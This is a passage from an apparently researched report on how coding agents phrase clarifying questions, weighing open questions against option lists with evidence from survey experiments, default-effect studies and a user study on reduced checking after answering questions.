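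The agent could also ask an open question first and then use options to check its understanding. Some designers work this way with clients. One, interviewed by Paludan and colleagues, described writing a brief and then asking the client, "Do you agree that this is the project we are working on?"

In the branch example, the agent would first ask which branches to delete. If the user replied "the merged ones", it would offer two options, local only or local and server. Under the earlier assumptions about how people reply, three-quarters of users need the follow-up. The two steps yield as much information as the original list but take 1.75 questions on average instead of one. In return, a user who means D can say so before seeing a list that leaves it out.

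In the second step, the agent could also ask about an edge case, as in GATE. After a user types "the merged ones", it might ask whether to include a merged branch that a colleague created. Someone who meant D but hadn't thought to mention it would probably notice the problem then, but the agent would first have to think of that case.

No published experiment seems to have compared an open question followed by a structured confirmation with either format alone. Handa and colleagues suggest a related combination for future work, in which a system asks open questions but processes the answers with a statistical model like OPEN's.

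## When the right answer is not listed

A user who means D (only their own branches) may type "just mine" under "Other", or may choose "Merged, local only" as close enough and give the agent a wrong answer. Whether a list works better than an open question depends heavily on how often people settle for the nearest option. Nobody seems to have measured this for coding agents, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and older experiments on judgement.

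### What a list takes for granted

Linguists call "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" an alternative question when the speaker wants to know which of the three it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses this example to explain presupposition, with a definition from the logicians Belnap and Steel. A question presupposes a statement if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer. This one presupposes that Jones lives in one of the three countries. Someone who knows he lives in France can reply that he lives in none of them, but most theorists class that reply as a correction rather than a direct answer.

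Alternative questions also suggest that only one of the alternatives is true. Mayr gives the example "Did John or Mary attend the party?", with stress on both names, in *On the presuppositional requirements of alternative questions*. The speaker seems to expect that one of them came, but not both. Pruitt and Roelofsen (2011) link this to a fall in pitch on the last alternative. A written menu that accepts only one selection has much the same effect.

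Without its "Other" line, the branch question presupposes that the user wants A, B or C. This is false for a user who wants D, or who wants the merged local branches deleted plus anything idle for 90 days, because neither choice is listed.

The question also implies that cleaning up means deleting, so a user who would rather archive the old branches has no correct answer to give.

The list can also lead the agent to treat everything not listed as settled. "Merged, local only" can be a true answer while other matters are still open, such as whether the user wants to keep a merged release branch. The list therefore doesn't presuppose, in Belnap and Steel's sense, that those matters are settled. The problem arises only when the agent takes the answer as enough to start deleting.

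Adding "Other" removes the first presupposition, at least logically, because the options now cover every possible wish about which branches to delete. A user can answer "just mine" directly. But "Other" doesn't prompt the user to question whether deletion is the right aim or to consider release branches.

Asking several questions at once can add presuppositions. Suppose the agent's second question is "If I delete the server copies, should I tell the team first?", with the options "Yes" and "No". Neither option applies to a user who has just chosen "Merged, local only". The encyclopedia discusses conditional questions like this one, where a reply that denies the condition, such as "you aren't deleting those", makes the question moot without resolving it as the speaker intended.

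### What surveys show about missing answers

For decades, survey researchers have studied what happens when a list leaves out the answer someone would have given. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one random group an open question and another a closed question on the same subject. One question asked for the most important thing children should learn to prepare for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on the list, but only about 5% gave an answer of that kind in their own words. According to Effortmark's *Book review*, the experiments broadly showed that open questions draw a much wider range of answers, including some the researchers would never have guessed.

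Either figure could be closer to what people believed. People who saw the list may have chosen an answer merely because it sounded good. But some people in the open group may have thought that answer too obvious to mention, and others may have put it in words that the researchers filed under another heading. If so, the list helped people recognise what they meant, which is the main argument for multiple-choice questions.

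Schuman and Jacqueline Scott ran a harder test in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), using a list they knew was bad. They asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In the open version, only about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. The closed version listed those four and told people they could name a different problem if they preferred, but 60% still picked one of the four.

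This experiment is fairly close to a structured question with an "Other" field, because it invited people to name something else. But it is an extreme case, since the researchers deliberately listed unlikely answers, while an agent tries to list likely ones.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a more sensible list, used in a poll after the 2008 US presidential election. Pollsters asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Some people answered in their own words. Others heard five issues, in random order, and could volunteer one that wasn't among them.

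| Answer | Five issues offered | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| An issue not among the five | 8% | 43% |

The economy was a good option to include, since people often named it even when nobody suggested it. But 43% of people in the open version named something outside the list, compared with only 8% of those who heard the five issues first. The economy's share rose by 23 percentage points, and each of the other four issues also gained at least a little.

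This list is still useful to a pollster because it identifies the economy as the leading issue. An agent has a harder job because it needs to know what one particular user wants, and a list that is roughly right about users in general can still be wrong for that user.

The answers people give without a list seem to be meaningful. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, concluded from an experiment that, on balance, open comments reflect people's important concerns. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answered open questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the subject rather than unable to put an answer into words. Still, people skip open questions more often than closed ones, both online and by phone, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher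 item nonresponse rates*.

People using an agent have more reason than survey respondents to object when the right answer is missing. A user who picks the wrong option may lose branches, while nothing happens to a respondent who picks "pollution" without meaning it. But objecting can also take more effort, because the user of a coding agent usually has to type the missing answer, while a person in a telephone poll only has to say it.

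### How often people use "Other"

To compare the two formats, let *w* be the chance that a user types the right answer under "Other" when it is missing from the list. No coding agent developer seems to have published this figure, but the two surveys allow a rough estimate.

In the 2008 poll, 43% of people who weren't read the list gave an answer outside it, compared with 8% of those who were. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 8/43 of the people whose answer was missing from the list volunteered it, so *w* would be about 0.19. In Schuman and Scott's experiment, about 98% of people had an answer outside the list, and at most 40% gave one when they saw the list, so *w* was at most about 0.41.

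These estimates may be too low. They count everyone who switched to a listed answer as wrong, but some people may have heard "the economy" and realised that it had mattered most. They also come from interviews on public affairs, and the 2008 respondents had no "Other" option.

Developers can't find *w* by counting how often people use "Other". Suppose 6% of answers to the branch question come through "Other". Perhaps 6% of users wanted something unlisted and all of them typed it, or perhaps 15% did and only two in five typed it (0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06). The list works very well in the first case, but in the second, nine in every hundred users have picked an answer they didn't want. A developer could tell the two cases apart as the pollsters did, by asking a random share of users the open question and comparing the answers.

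Open questions also help survey designers write better lists of options. According to Pew Research Center, they sometimes ask an open question in a pilot study and turn the most common answers into options. An agent that writes a question for one user mid-task has no pilot answers to use. Its options come from the same reading of the request as its first guess, so a meaning it overlooked then will probably be missing from the list too.

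Benchmarks give some idea of how often this happens. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, none of the options fit for about 12% of answers. The agent's lists were complete for only 31% of Hu and colleagues' database tasks.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

People may fail to use "Other" because they don't notice that anything is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram that sorts the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to judge the safety of complex systems.

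*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment again. One group of college students saw a full tree with six main causes, such as battery, fuel and ignition problems. Two other groups saw trees with only three of the six. Every tree also had a branch labeled "All Other Problems", and the instructions warned that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell under each branch.

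Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "All Other Problems" and another 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief, the three branches missing from one of the shorter trees. If students with that shorter tree had allowed for the missing branches, they would have put 46.8% under "All Other Problems". They put only about double the original 7.8% there, which means they moved roughly a fifth of the missing failures to that category and spread the rest over the three causes they could see.

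A second study found the same result. People who saw a shortened tree, with some of the causes left out, also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. They surely knew that ignition systems fail, but they didn't apply that knowledge to a diagram that left ignition out. An experienced programmer might overlook a gap in a list of branch options in the same way, despite knowing that colleagues have branches too.

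However, the participants in the experiment gave estimates rather than choosing among options. The results are also weak evidence about a user who had their own branches in mind when typing the request, because that user already knows the missing answer and only has to compare it with the list. They apply better to someone who would object to losing a colleague's branch but hasn't thought about colleagues yet. That person has to think of the missing option unprompted, which the students and mechanics mostly failed to do.

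Another Pew experiment suggests that a broad label is a poor substitute for a specific one, and "Other" is the broadest label. In January 2002, pollsters asked people whether domestic or foreign policy should matter more to President Bush, and 34% chose foreign policy. When the pollsters replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose that. The narrower label attracted more support even though most people would count the war on terrorism as largely foreign policy. The comparison isn't perfect, since fighting terrorism also involves security at home.

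### What the agent can wrongly infer from a choice

The agent also makes a mistake if it reads too much into the user's selection. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this problem in robots that learn what people want by watching what they do.

The paper opens with the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The robot is wrong about the choice set, which is the set of alternatives the shopper was choosing from.

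Robots of this kind often assume that people usually, but not always, pick the best option available. If *r*(*c*) is how much a person with given preferences would value option *c*, the probability of choosing *c* is

P(*c*) = exp(β*r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β*r*(*c*′)),

where the sum runs over every option in the choice set. A larger β means that the person picks the best option more reliably. After seeing a choice, the robot raises its belief in preferences that made the choice likely and lowers its belief in the others.

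The peanut example shows why the sum matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to care about value or about packaging. A shopper who cares about value rates the cheap packet 2 and the flashy one 0, and a shopper who cares about packaging does the reverse. With β at 1 and both packets in the choice set, the first shopper would buy the flashy packet 12% of the time and the second would buy it 88% of the time. If the robot sees the shopper buy the flashy packet, it becomes 88% sure that the shopper cares about packaging. If it knew that the shopper had noticed only the flashy packet, it would learn nothing from the purchase and stay at 50%.

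The researchers then measured the harm in four simulated grids, where a robot has to reach a goal and may cross lava on the way. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot inferred the person's preferences while assuming that a different set of routes was available. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the true set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

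| The robot's mistake | Could the person choose the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out routes the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best route, the mistakes made almost no difference on average. The researchers proved that under certain conditions the average regret must be zero. If the person would pick the same route from either set, swapping the two sets turns each harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. The mistakes did real harm when the best route was one that only the robot thought the person could choose.

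A few very bad runs pulled the average regret up to 2.059. The worst had a regret of 24.7, while the median was zero for every kind of mistake. In the worst kind of case, the person has only bad routes to choose from and picks the least bad, which is long and crosses a lot of lava. The robot assumes that shorter routes with less lava were available, so it thinks the person chose the worst one. It concludes that the person likes long routes and lava, when they want to avoid both.

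A structured question avoids some of this confusion, because the agent wrote the options and knows which ones the user saw. But the agent may still misinterpret the user's selection. If it assumes that anyone who wanted something else would have typed it under "Other", it treats the selection as a rejection of everything that isn't on the list, including ideas the user never thought of.

Of 100 people who type the branch request, 50 mean A and 15 mean D. Suppose that six of the 15 type their answer and nine press 1, and that everyone else picks correctly. Then 59 people press 1, and nine of them, or 15%, mean D. Pressing 1 therefore rules out B and C but leaves D as likely as it was before the agent asked. An agent that assumes all 15 would have typed their answer puts the chance of D at zero when someone presses 1.

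This matches the fourth row of the table, where the robot assumes the person could choose something better but, in effect, they couldn't. Freedman and colleagues suggest a robot should err on the side of assuming a large choice set, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That wouldn't help here, since the agent's error is assuming too large a set. Their other suggestion, that the robot check its assumed choice set with the person, fits better. Before deleting anything, the agent could ask whether the list left out something the user cares about, though this would give the user another question to answer.

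The experiments used simple simulated worlds and mostly random choice sets, so the figures don't measure how often coding agents go wrong. A menu selection is also a more direct instruction than a demonstrated route. The work is mainly useful for showing how a perfectly accurate record of someone's choice can lead to a false belief about what they want.

### When a list does worse than an open question

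If the agent silently acts on A, it has a 0.5 probability of misunderstanding the branch request.

A structured question can go wrong in two ways. Let *u* be the chance that the right answer is missing from the list, and *s* the chance that a user selects the wrong line when the right one is there. With *w* as before, the chance of a misunderstanding is

(1 − *u*)*s* + *u*(1 − *w*).

The first part covers users whose answer is on the list but who press the wrong key. The second covers users whose answer is missing and who pick a listed one anyway. In the branch example *u* is 0.15. If *s* is 0.03 and *w* is 0.4, the result is

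0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.0255 + 0.09 = 0.1155.

All of these inputs are invented, although 0.4 is close to the upper limit from Schuman and Scott's experiment. The formula also assumes that the agent always reads a reply under "Other" correctly.

Now suppose that the agent asks the free-text question and misreads 10% of the replies. The open question then does slightly better than the list, at 0.10 against 0.1155. The list catches up when *w* reaches about 0.50:

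| Chance of using "Other" when the answer is missing (*w*) | Chance of a misunderstanding with a list |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% |
| 0.19 (estimate from the 2008 poll) | 14.7% |
| 0.40 | 11.6% |
| 0.50 | 10.1% |
| 0.75 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 2.6% |

Either way of asking is far better than guessing. Even if nobody used "Other", the list would cut the chance of misunderstanding from 50% to less than 18%.

The choice between a list and free text is much closer, and small changes in the inputs can reverse it. If the agent also misreads 10% of the replies under "Other", the list needs a *w* of about 0.56 to match free text. If *w* stays at 0.4 but the right answer is missing for fewer than about 12% of users, the list does better. The options failed to fit at roughly that rate in Ge and colleagues' test.

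The 10% for free text matters just as much. Agents in SWE-Clar got some requirements wrong or incomplete even after the client had fully disclosed them, so 10% is plausible for a clear reply. But people often reply vaguely. If everyone who means A or B types "the merged ones" and the agent takes this to mean A, it will misunderstand everyone who means B, a quarter of all users. The list then does better whatever the value of *w*.

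The formula counts every misunderstanding equally, although some do more harm than others. A user who means B and ends up with A still has to delete some branches on the server, while someone who means D and settles for C could lose a colleague's unfinished work.

With *w* at 0.4, more than three-quarters of the list's errors come from the missing answer and the rest from pressing the wrong key. A clearer layout would therefore help much less than a better set of options. If the agent added "Only branches I created" as a fourth option, which AskUserQuestion allows, the chance of a misunderstanding would fall to 3%. To come up with that option, the agent could check the project's history, which records who made each change, before writing its question. It would see several people's names there and might infer that the user cares whose branches it deletes.

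## How order and recommendation affect the choice

Adding "Only branches I created" makes the branch question cover all four meanings and lowers the chance of a misunderstanding to 3%. But that figure assumes that people choose the wrong option by mistake at the same rate however the agent arranges the list. The agent also decides which option comes first, whether to recommend one, whether to ask for a yes or no, and how many lines to give each possibility. Those decisions may change a person's answer even if the list covers the same meanings.

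### Taking the first acceptable answer

Survey researchers use "satisficing" to mean giving an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one. Höhne and Lenzner (2015), in *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, summarise Jon Krosnick's theory of why people do it. Answering carefully means understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgement and turning it into a response. People put less effort into these steps when the question is hard, when they find such work difficult, or when they care little about the result.

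In a written list, satisficing, or settling for a good enough answer, favours the options near the top. Some people stop at the first acceptable option, while others read them all but think less about the later ones. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the theory predicts that satisficing favours the last ones, because people remember them best.

A satisficing user, who takes the first acceptable option, will still choose correctly if only one option is acceptable, but may choose wrongly if several seem acceptable. A user who means B (merged branches, on the server too) may read "Merged, local only", think that sounds right, and press 1 without reading line 2. If B came first, a user who means A could make the opposite mistake, and the agent would delete branches from a server that colleagues depend on. An agent could therefore limit the damage by putting the least destructive option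 first.

### Where people look

Eye-tracking studies of web surveys support part of this theory. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008) found in *Eye-Tracking Data* that respondents looked longer at the first few options than at those near the end, which helps explain why people tend to pick early options regardless of content. Respondents were also reluctant to read definitions one click away, or to pay attention to options that the page hid at first. If an agent puts a warning in a description that the user has to open, many users will probably miss it.

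Höhne and Lenzner had 84 people in Germany rate statements on six-point scales. The scales ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" for one group and in the reverse order for the other. When "disagree strongly" was at the top of a vertical scale, people looked at the top half about 3.0 times on average and the bottom half 1.5 times. When "agree strongly" was at the top, the averages were 2.5 and 1.8. Most people never looked at the bottom option.

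Their answers hardly changed, though. On the vertical scales, the two groups' averages differed by a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. The researchers estimated that detecting a difference of that size would take about 250 people per group. People who looked longer at the top half were more likely to answer from it, but that doesn't show that looking caused the choice, since people also look at the line they are about to pick.

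Other studies of rating scales mostly found small effects too. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* lists ten. In nine of them, reversing the scale changed the average answer by less than 0.2 standard deviations, and in the other the difference was 0.66.

The branch list may be more vulnerable to order effects than a rating scale, where someone who has read "agree strongly" can guess the other options. A user who has read only "Merged, local only" can't guess that "Inactive for 90 days" is also on the list. But the agent's list has at most four lines, and its user has more to lose than a survey respondent. Order alone probably has the most effect on users who are in a hurry or have no firm preference.

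### How strong defaults are

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared a group that got an option unless they opted out with a group that had to opt in, the two systems countries use for organ donation. When people could only accept or decline, making the option the default raised the share who ended up with it by 27 percentage points. Across all the results, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

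The results varied widely. Defaults had a significant positive effect in 46 cases, no significant effect in 10, and a significant negative effect in 2. The researchers attributed about 98% of the variation to differences between the studies rather than to sampling error, so a developer can't assume that a default would add 27 points in a coding agent.

Time pressure may explain some of the variation in default effects. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) argue that earlier writers made these effects sound more uniform than they are. Across their four experiments and a small meta-analysis, defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A user who answers in two seconds to get the agent moving again is closer to the people who had to decide quickly. Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, since defaults also raise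 enrolment in workplace pensions, where employees have much longer to decide.

### A recommendation is weaker than a default, usually

A structured question normally has no default that takes effect if the user does nothing. Claude Code, for example, waits until the user answers. A recommendation only marks one option as the agent's choice, and the user still has to press a key.

Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three ways in which a default can influence people:

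- **Endorsement:** people take it as advice from whoever designed the choice.
- **Ease:** keeping it takes less effort than changing it.
- **Endowment:** people see it as what they already have, and judge the alternatives as gains or losses from there.

A recommendation keeps a default's endorsement but loses most of its ease and endowment. To see which of the three mattered, the researchers had two trained raters judge how much each study's design relied on each one. Defaults tended to have larger effects in studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment, while ease made no detectable difference. This suggests that a recommendation could keep a good part of a default's influence if the user trusts the agent.

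This evidence is still indirect. The raters judged from descriptions of the studies, their scores explained little of the variation, and every study had a real default. The 27-point difference is between making one option the default and making the other the default, so adding a default where there was none may have closer to half that effect. The meta-analysis left out comparisons with a forced choice, which would have most closely matched a structured question.

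The interface can turn a recommendation into a default. If the highlight starts on the first line and Enter accepts it, the first option is preselected in practice. A note in *codex rs*, a copy of the code for OpenAI's Codex agent, describes changes that made the question screen safer by preventing "silent auto-selection". The agent's instructions can have the same effect. In early 2026, Codex's planning instructions (*Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*) told the model to go ahead with the recommended option if the user didn't answer.

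### What the tools tell the model to do

Both Claude Code and Codex have put the recommended option first and labelled it. The clearest evidence is in the model's instructions rather than the companies' user guides. According to *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the program's source, Claude should put any option it recommends first and add "(Recommended)" to the label, but it doesn't have to recommend one. An early-2026 copy of the Codex tool contains nearly the same rule. Builder Methods' *Clarifying Questions (AskUserQuestion tool) in Claude Code*, a lesson from an independent course, also describes questions with recommendations and an explanation under each option.

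Either rule could change with a new release. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version of Codex in which the agent sends a question with an optional list of suggested answers.

Listing the recommended option first draws more attention to it, and the label adds an endorsement. If 80% of users pick it, a developer can't tell how many followed the advice, how many stopped reading after the first option, and how many wanted it anyway.

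Short option descriptions may make a "(Recommended)" label more influential, because the user has little else to go on. In *Structured Input Showdown*, the developer Liao gave several coding tools the same questions with detailed options. Claude Code shortened the long descriptions, and Codex often reduced them to a few keywords.

### When a recommendation helps

A recommendation is useful when the agent knows something the user doesn't. Suppose the agent asks whether to archive each deleted branch under a tag or save a list of commit IDs, so that the branches can be recovered. Many users will have no opinion, but the agent can see which method suits the project.

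A good order can also help users by directing their attention to what matters. In tests of a medical decision aid, *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA* found that patients spent 23% of their viewing time on the first treatment feature in a list and 13% on the last. A version designed to steer patients towards better decisions raised the share of time spent on the feature they cared about most from 18% to 30%. However, the patients were weighing up features rather than choosing between answers.

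The branch question is different because it asks what the user wants, and the agent has no special knowledge of that. If 100 users see the complete list with "Merged, local only" first and recommended, 50 of them mean A, using the invented numbers. If 3% of those 50 would have pressed the wrong key without the label, the label can prevent one or two mistakes. The other 50 want something else, so the label can only mislead them. If it leads more than about 3% of them to choose A, it causes more misunderstandings than it prevents.

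Recommending an option also makes the answers less informative. Suppose 20 of 100 users accept the recommended option, A, without reading the list, the other 80 choose correctly, and half of each group wants A. Sixty users then choose A, but ten of them want B, C or D. For the 20 who didn't read the list, asking was no more accurate than assuming A without asking, which would also be right half the time. But after asking, the agent may treat its own guess as the user's decision.

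*prompt (#9777)*, an earlier version of Codex's planning instructions, told the model to recommend a default that matched the user's apparent goals. If the agent has misread those goals, it will recommend the wrong option, just as it would have guessed wrong without asking. The user may not get another chance to compare the alternatives. Ronacher (2025), a programmer who examined Claude Code's plan mode, quotes an instruction that the final plan should contain only the recommended approach.

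A sensible rule would be for agents to recommend methods and stay neutral about aims. For the branch question, the agent could describe the consequences ("nothing on the server changes") without recommending an outcome. But many real questions involve both methods and aims. Whether to keep an old function working after a redesign depends partly on technical considerations and partly on whom the user is willing to inconvenience.

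### Questions that invite a yes

Satisficing can also lead people to agree with whatever a question proposes. Yes/no questions are particularly prone to this because they name only one course of action. Most of the human-written clarifying questions in AGENT-CQ were yes/no questions, and Anthropic mentions yes/no confirmations among the questions Claude may ask.

Suppose that 30% of users want the server copies deleted, and that 20% of users say yes to any question. If the agent asks "Should I delete the server copies?", 44% will say yes (the 20% who always agree, plus 30% of the other 80%). If it asks "Should I keep the server copies?", 76% will say yes, which leaves 24% in favour of deletion. A developer could measure this effect by giving each wording to a random half of users. If everyone answered according to their wishes, the two yes rates would add up to 100%. Here they add up to 120%,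 and the extra 20 points come from the people who agree either way.

Naming both alternatives, as in "Should I delete or keep the server copies?", is better than asking a yes-or-no question because it gives people nothing to agree with, although one alternative still has to come first. It also makes the recorded answer clearer, because "Keep", unlike "Yes", means the same thing however the question was worded.

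### One possibility on two lines

The agent can also influence the answer by splitting one possibility into several options. In the fault-tree experiments, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people gave the same cause of car trouble more importance when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one.

Suppose the agent offers A, B and "Inactive for 90 days", then adds "Inactive for 180 days". For a user who picks at random, the chance of choosing deletion by age, the choice most likely to destroy unmerged work, rises from one in three to one in two. Few users pick at random, but someone with no clear preference may take the two age options as a sign that deleting by age is normal. The added option also uses the last of the four that Claude Code allows, leaving no room for "Only branches I created".

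Codex's planning instructions specified mutually exclusive options, which doesn't prevent this. The agent can avoid it by first asking whether to choose branches by merge status, age or owner, and then, if the user says age, asking how many days. Some users would then have to answer a second question.

### How to test this with agents

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the order or the recommendation in a list of options that a language model wrote for its own user. Applying the results on surveys and defaults to coding agents is therefore an inference. The effects could be weaker with coding agents, because users care more about their own projects than about a questionnaire, or stronger, because users may trust the agent more than they would trust a pollster.

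A direct test would be fairly simple. Programmers would mark every old branch in copies of their own projects "keep" or "delete". A few days later, an agent would ask them the branch question. The researchers would randomise the order of the options and, separately, which option carried the "(Recommended)" label. Some participants would see no label. The researchers could then compare each person's choice with their earlier marks.

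Randomising the order of the options and the recommendation separately would show how much each affects the choice, and whether they have a greater effect together. Recording people's preferences beforehand is just as important, because people who follow good advice and people who give in to a bad suggestion both pick the recommended option. Researchers should report the results separately for cases where the recommendation matched the person's recorded preference and cases where it didn't.

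If the label raised the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 60%, such a test would need nearly 400 people per group to detect the difference reliably. It would probably understate the label's effect, since participants who have already gone through their branches one by one will have thought about them more than most users do before typing "clean up the old branches".

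## Whether people check less after answering

When an agent returns finished work, the user is often the last person who can catch a mistake. Answering the agent's question earlier may change how carefully the user checks that work.

People generally like being asked clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies in which 163 people in total asked language models their own health questions. Participants valued an assistant that asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomised, blinded comparison, they rated such an assistant more helpful, relevant and tailored than a baseline. But these ratings don't show whether people read the answers critically, and studies of elicitation such as GATE mostly measure how well the system learned someone's preferences.

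### Two questions before the answer

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do with the answer. In the study, 180 people used a chat assistant for everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or booking a group dinner. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two structured questions with two options each.

Each participant worked through three of six scenarios. Each scenario had three decisions, and each decision combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the scenario left open. The requirements stayed on screen beside the chat. The assistant asked only about preferences, and only for two of the three decisions.

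The researchers prepared and checked every paragraph of the recommendations in advance, rather than having a model write them live. A program then combined three paragraphs, one per decision, into a response of about 200 words. Each participant received three responses, of which one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. For participants who had answered questions, one fault was in a decision they had been asked about and the other was in the decision they had not been asked about.

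The instructions told participants to judge each response against the requirements, but never mentioned errors. After at least 20 seconds of reading, participants either accepted the response unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

The researchers planted broken requirements because people could sometimes find them. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error, which required checking a paragraph against its source.

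### A smart lock that arrives too late

In one scenario, the participant needs a smart lock so that a neighbour can come in and look after the cat:

| Decision | Fixed requirement | Open preference |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | A keypad at the door | Replace the deadbolt or keep it |
| Installation | Finished within one week | Fit it yourself or pay someone |
| Access | Entry for all eleven daily visits | A code that stays active or approval for each visit |

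Suppose the assistant asks about installation and the participant chooses to fit the lock themselves. Both the correct and the faulty paragraph recommend this at no charge. The correct one says the job can be finished within five days, while the faulty one mentions that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive.

The faulty paragraph follows the participant's choice but misses the deadline by at least a week. The assistant understood the preference, and no answer to its question could have prevented the fault. The participant can catch it just by comparing the two weeks in the paragraph with the one week in the list of requirements.

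Other participants saw the same late bracket after the assistant had asked about the lock and access but not about installation. Each of the 18 possible faults appeared equally often in decisions the assistant had asked about and in decisions it hadn't, so differences between the two cases can't be due to some faults being easier to spot.

### Faster reading and more acceptance

People who had answered questions spent less time on the responses and accepted more of them, whether or not they contained a fault:

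| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reading the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Time on the evaluation page | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | Yes |
| Responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct responses accepted | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty responses accepted | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Responses where people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
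| Faulty paragraphs left unchanged | 57% | 66% | No |
| Faults named in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faults people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |

The questions made people more willing to accept a response, but apparently no worse at telling correct responses from faulty ones. People accepted correct responses 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones when they were asked questions, compared with 22 points when they weren't.

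Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the responses suited people better. For the group that wasn't asked questions, the program picked a preference at random for every decision, so someone who wanted a professional to fit the lock might be told to do it themselves. People in that group asked for a different option because of personal taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% in the group that answered questions.

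This makes the rise from 39% to 52% harder to interpret. Someone who never noticed the late bracket might still have rejected the response because they didn't want to fit a lock, and the study would count that as rejecting a faulty response. The last three rows of the table show measures tied more closely to the fault. On all three, checking appears weaker after questions, but each difference could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the effects are real but too small to establish with 180 participants.

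Shorter reading times may not mean that people checked less. Neither time in the table includes the time people spent answering the questions. People who had just weighed up fitting a lock themselves against paying someone to do it may have needed less time to understand a paragraph about that choice. The time on the evaluation page also fell partly because people had less to write. They made a written request for 40% of responses after answering questions, compared with 54% without them.

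### Faults in the matters people were asked about

The comparison within the group that answered questions gives clearer evidence of weaker checking. People missed more faults in the decisions they had been asked about:

| Faulty responses | No questions | Questions, fault elsewhere | Questions, fault in a matter asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Faulty paragraph left unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
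| Fault named in a written request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Fault later said to be noticed | 50% | 43% | 37% |

The last two columns differ reliably in every row except the bottom one. People who had answered questions did worse mainly when the fault was in something the assistant had raised. When the fault was elsewhere, they did about as well as people who had answered none, even though they read faster.

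The results give no sign that a question made people read the part about its subject more closely. The researchers had considered this opposite effect possible, since an assistant's question about installation, for example, might have reminded people of the installation deadline.

Random preferences don't easily explain the gap between 43% and 60%. Every response in this group had exactly one paragraph with a randomly chosen preference, regardless of where the fault was, so people had about as much reason to complain about taste in both cases.

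If users of coding agents also check less after answering a question, they would check less where checking is most valuable, because a well-designed agent asks about the decisions where a mistake would matter most.

### Noticing a fault without acting on it

At the end of the study, the researchers explained both faults to each participant, then asked whether they had noticed them. People who said they had noticed a fault still left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected a problem left it unchanged 90% of the time, about as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Hindsight may have affected some of these answers.

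A vague suspicion therefore did almost nothing to protect people. Similarly, in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some participants who relied too heavily on a chatbot paused as though they doubted its answer, then typed follow-up questions to the same chatbot instead of checking an outside source. One reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

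Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the questions led people to detect fewer faults or to do less about the faults they detected.

### Why an answered question can feel settled

One explanation comes from a theory of conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that saying something isn't enough to communicate it. The people talking also have to establish that the listener has understood, a process called grounding.

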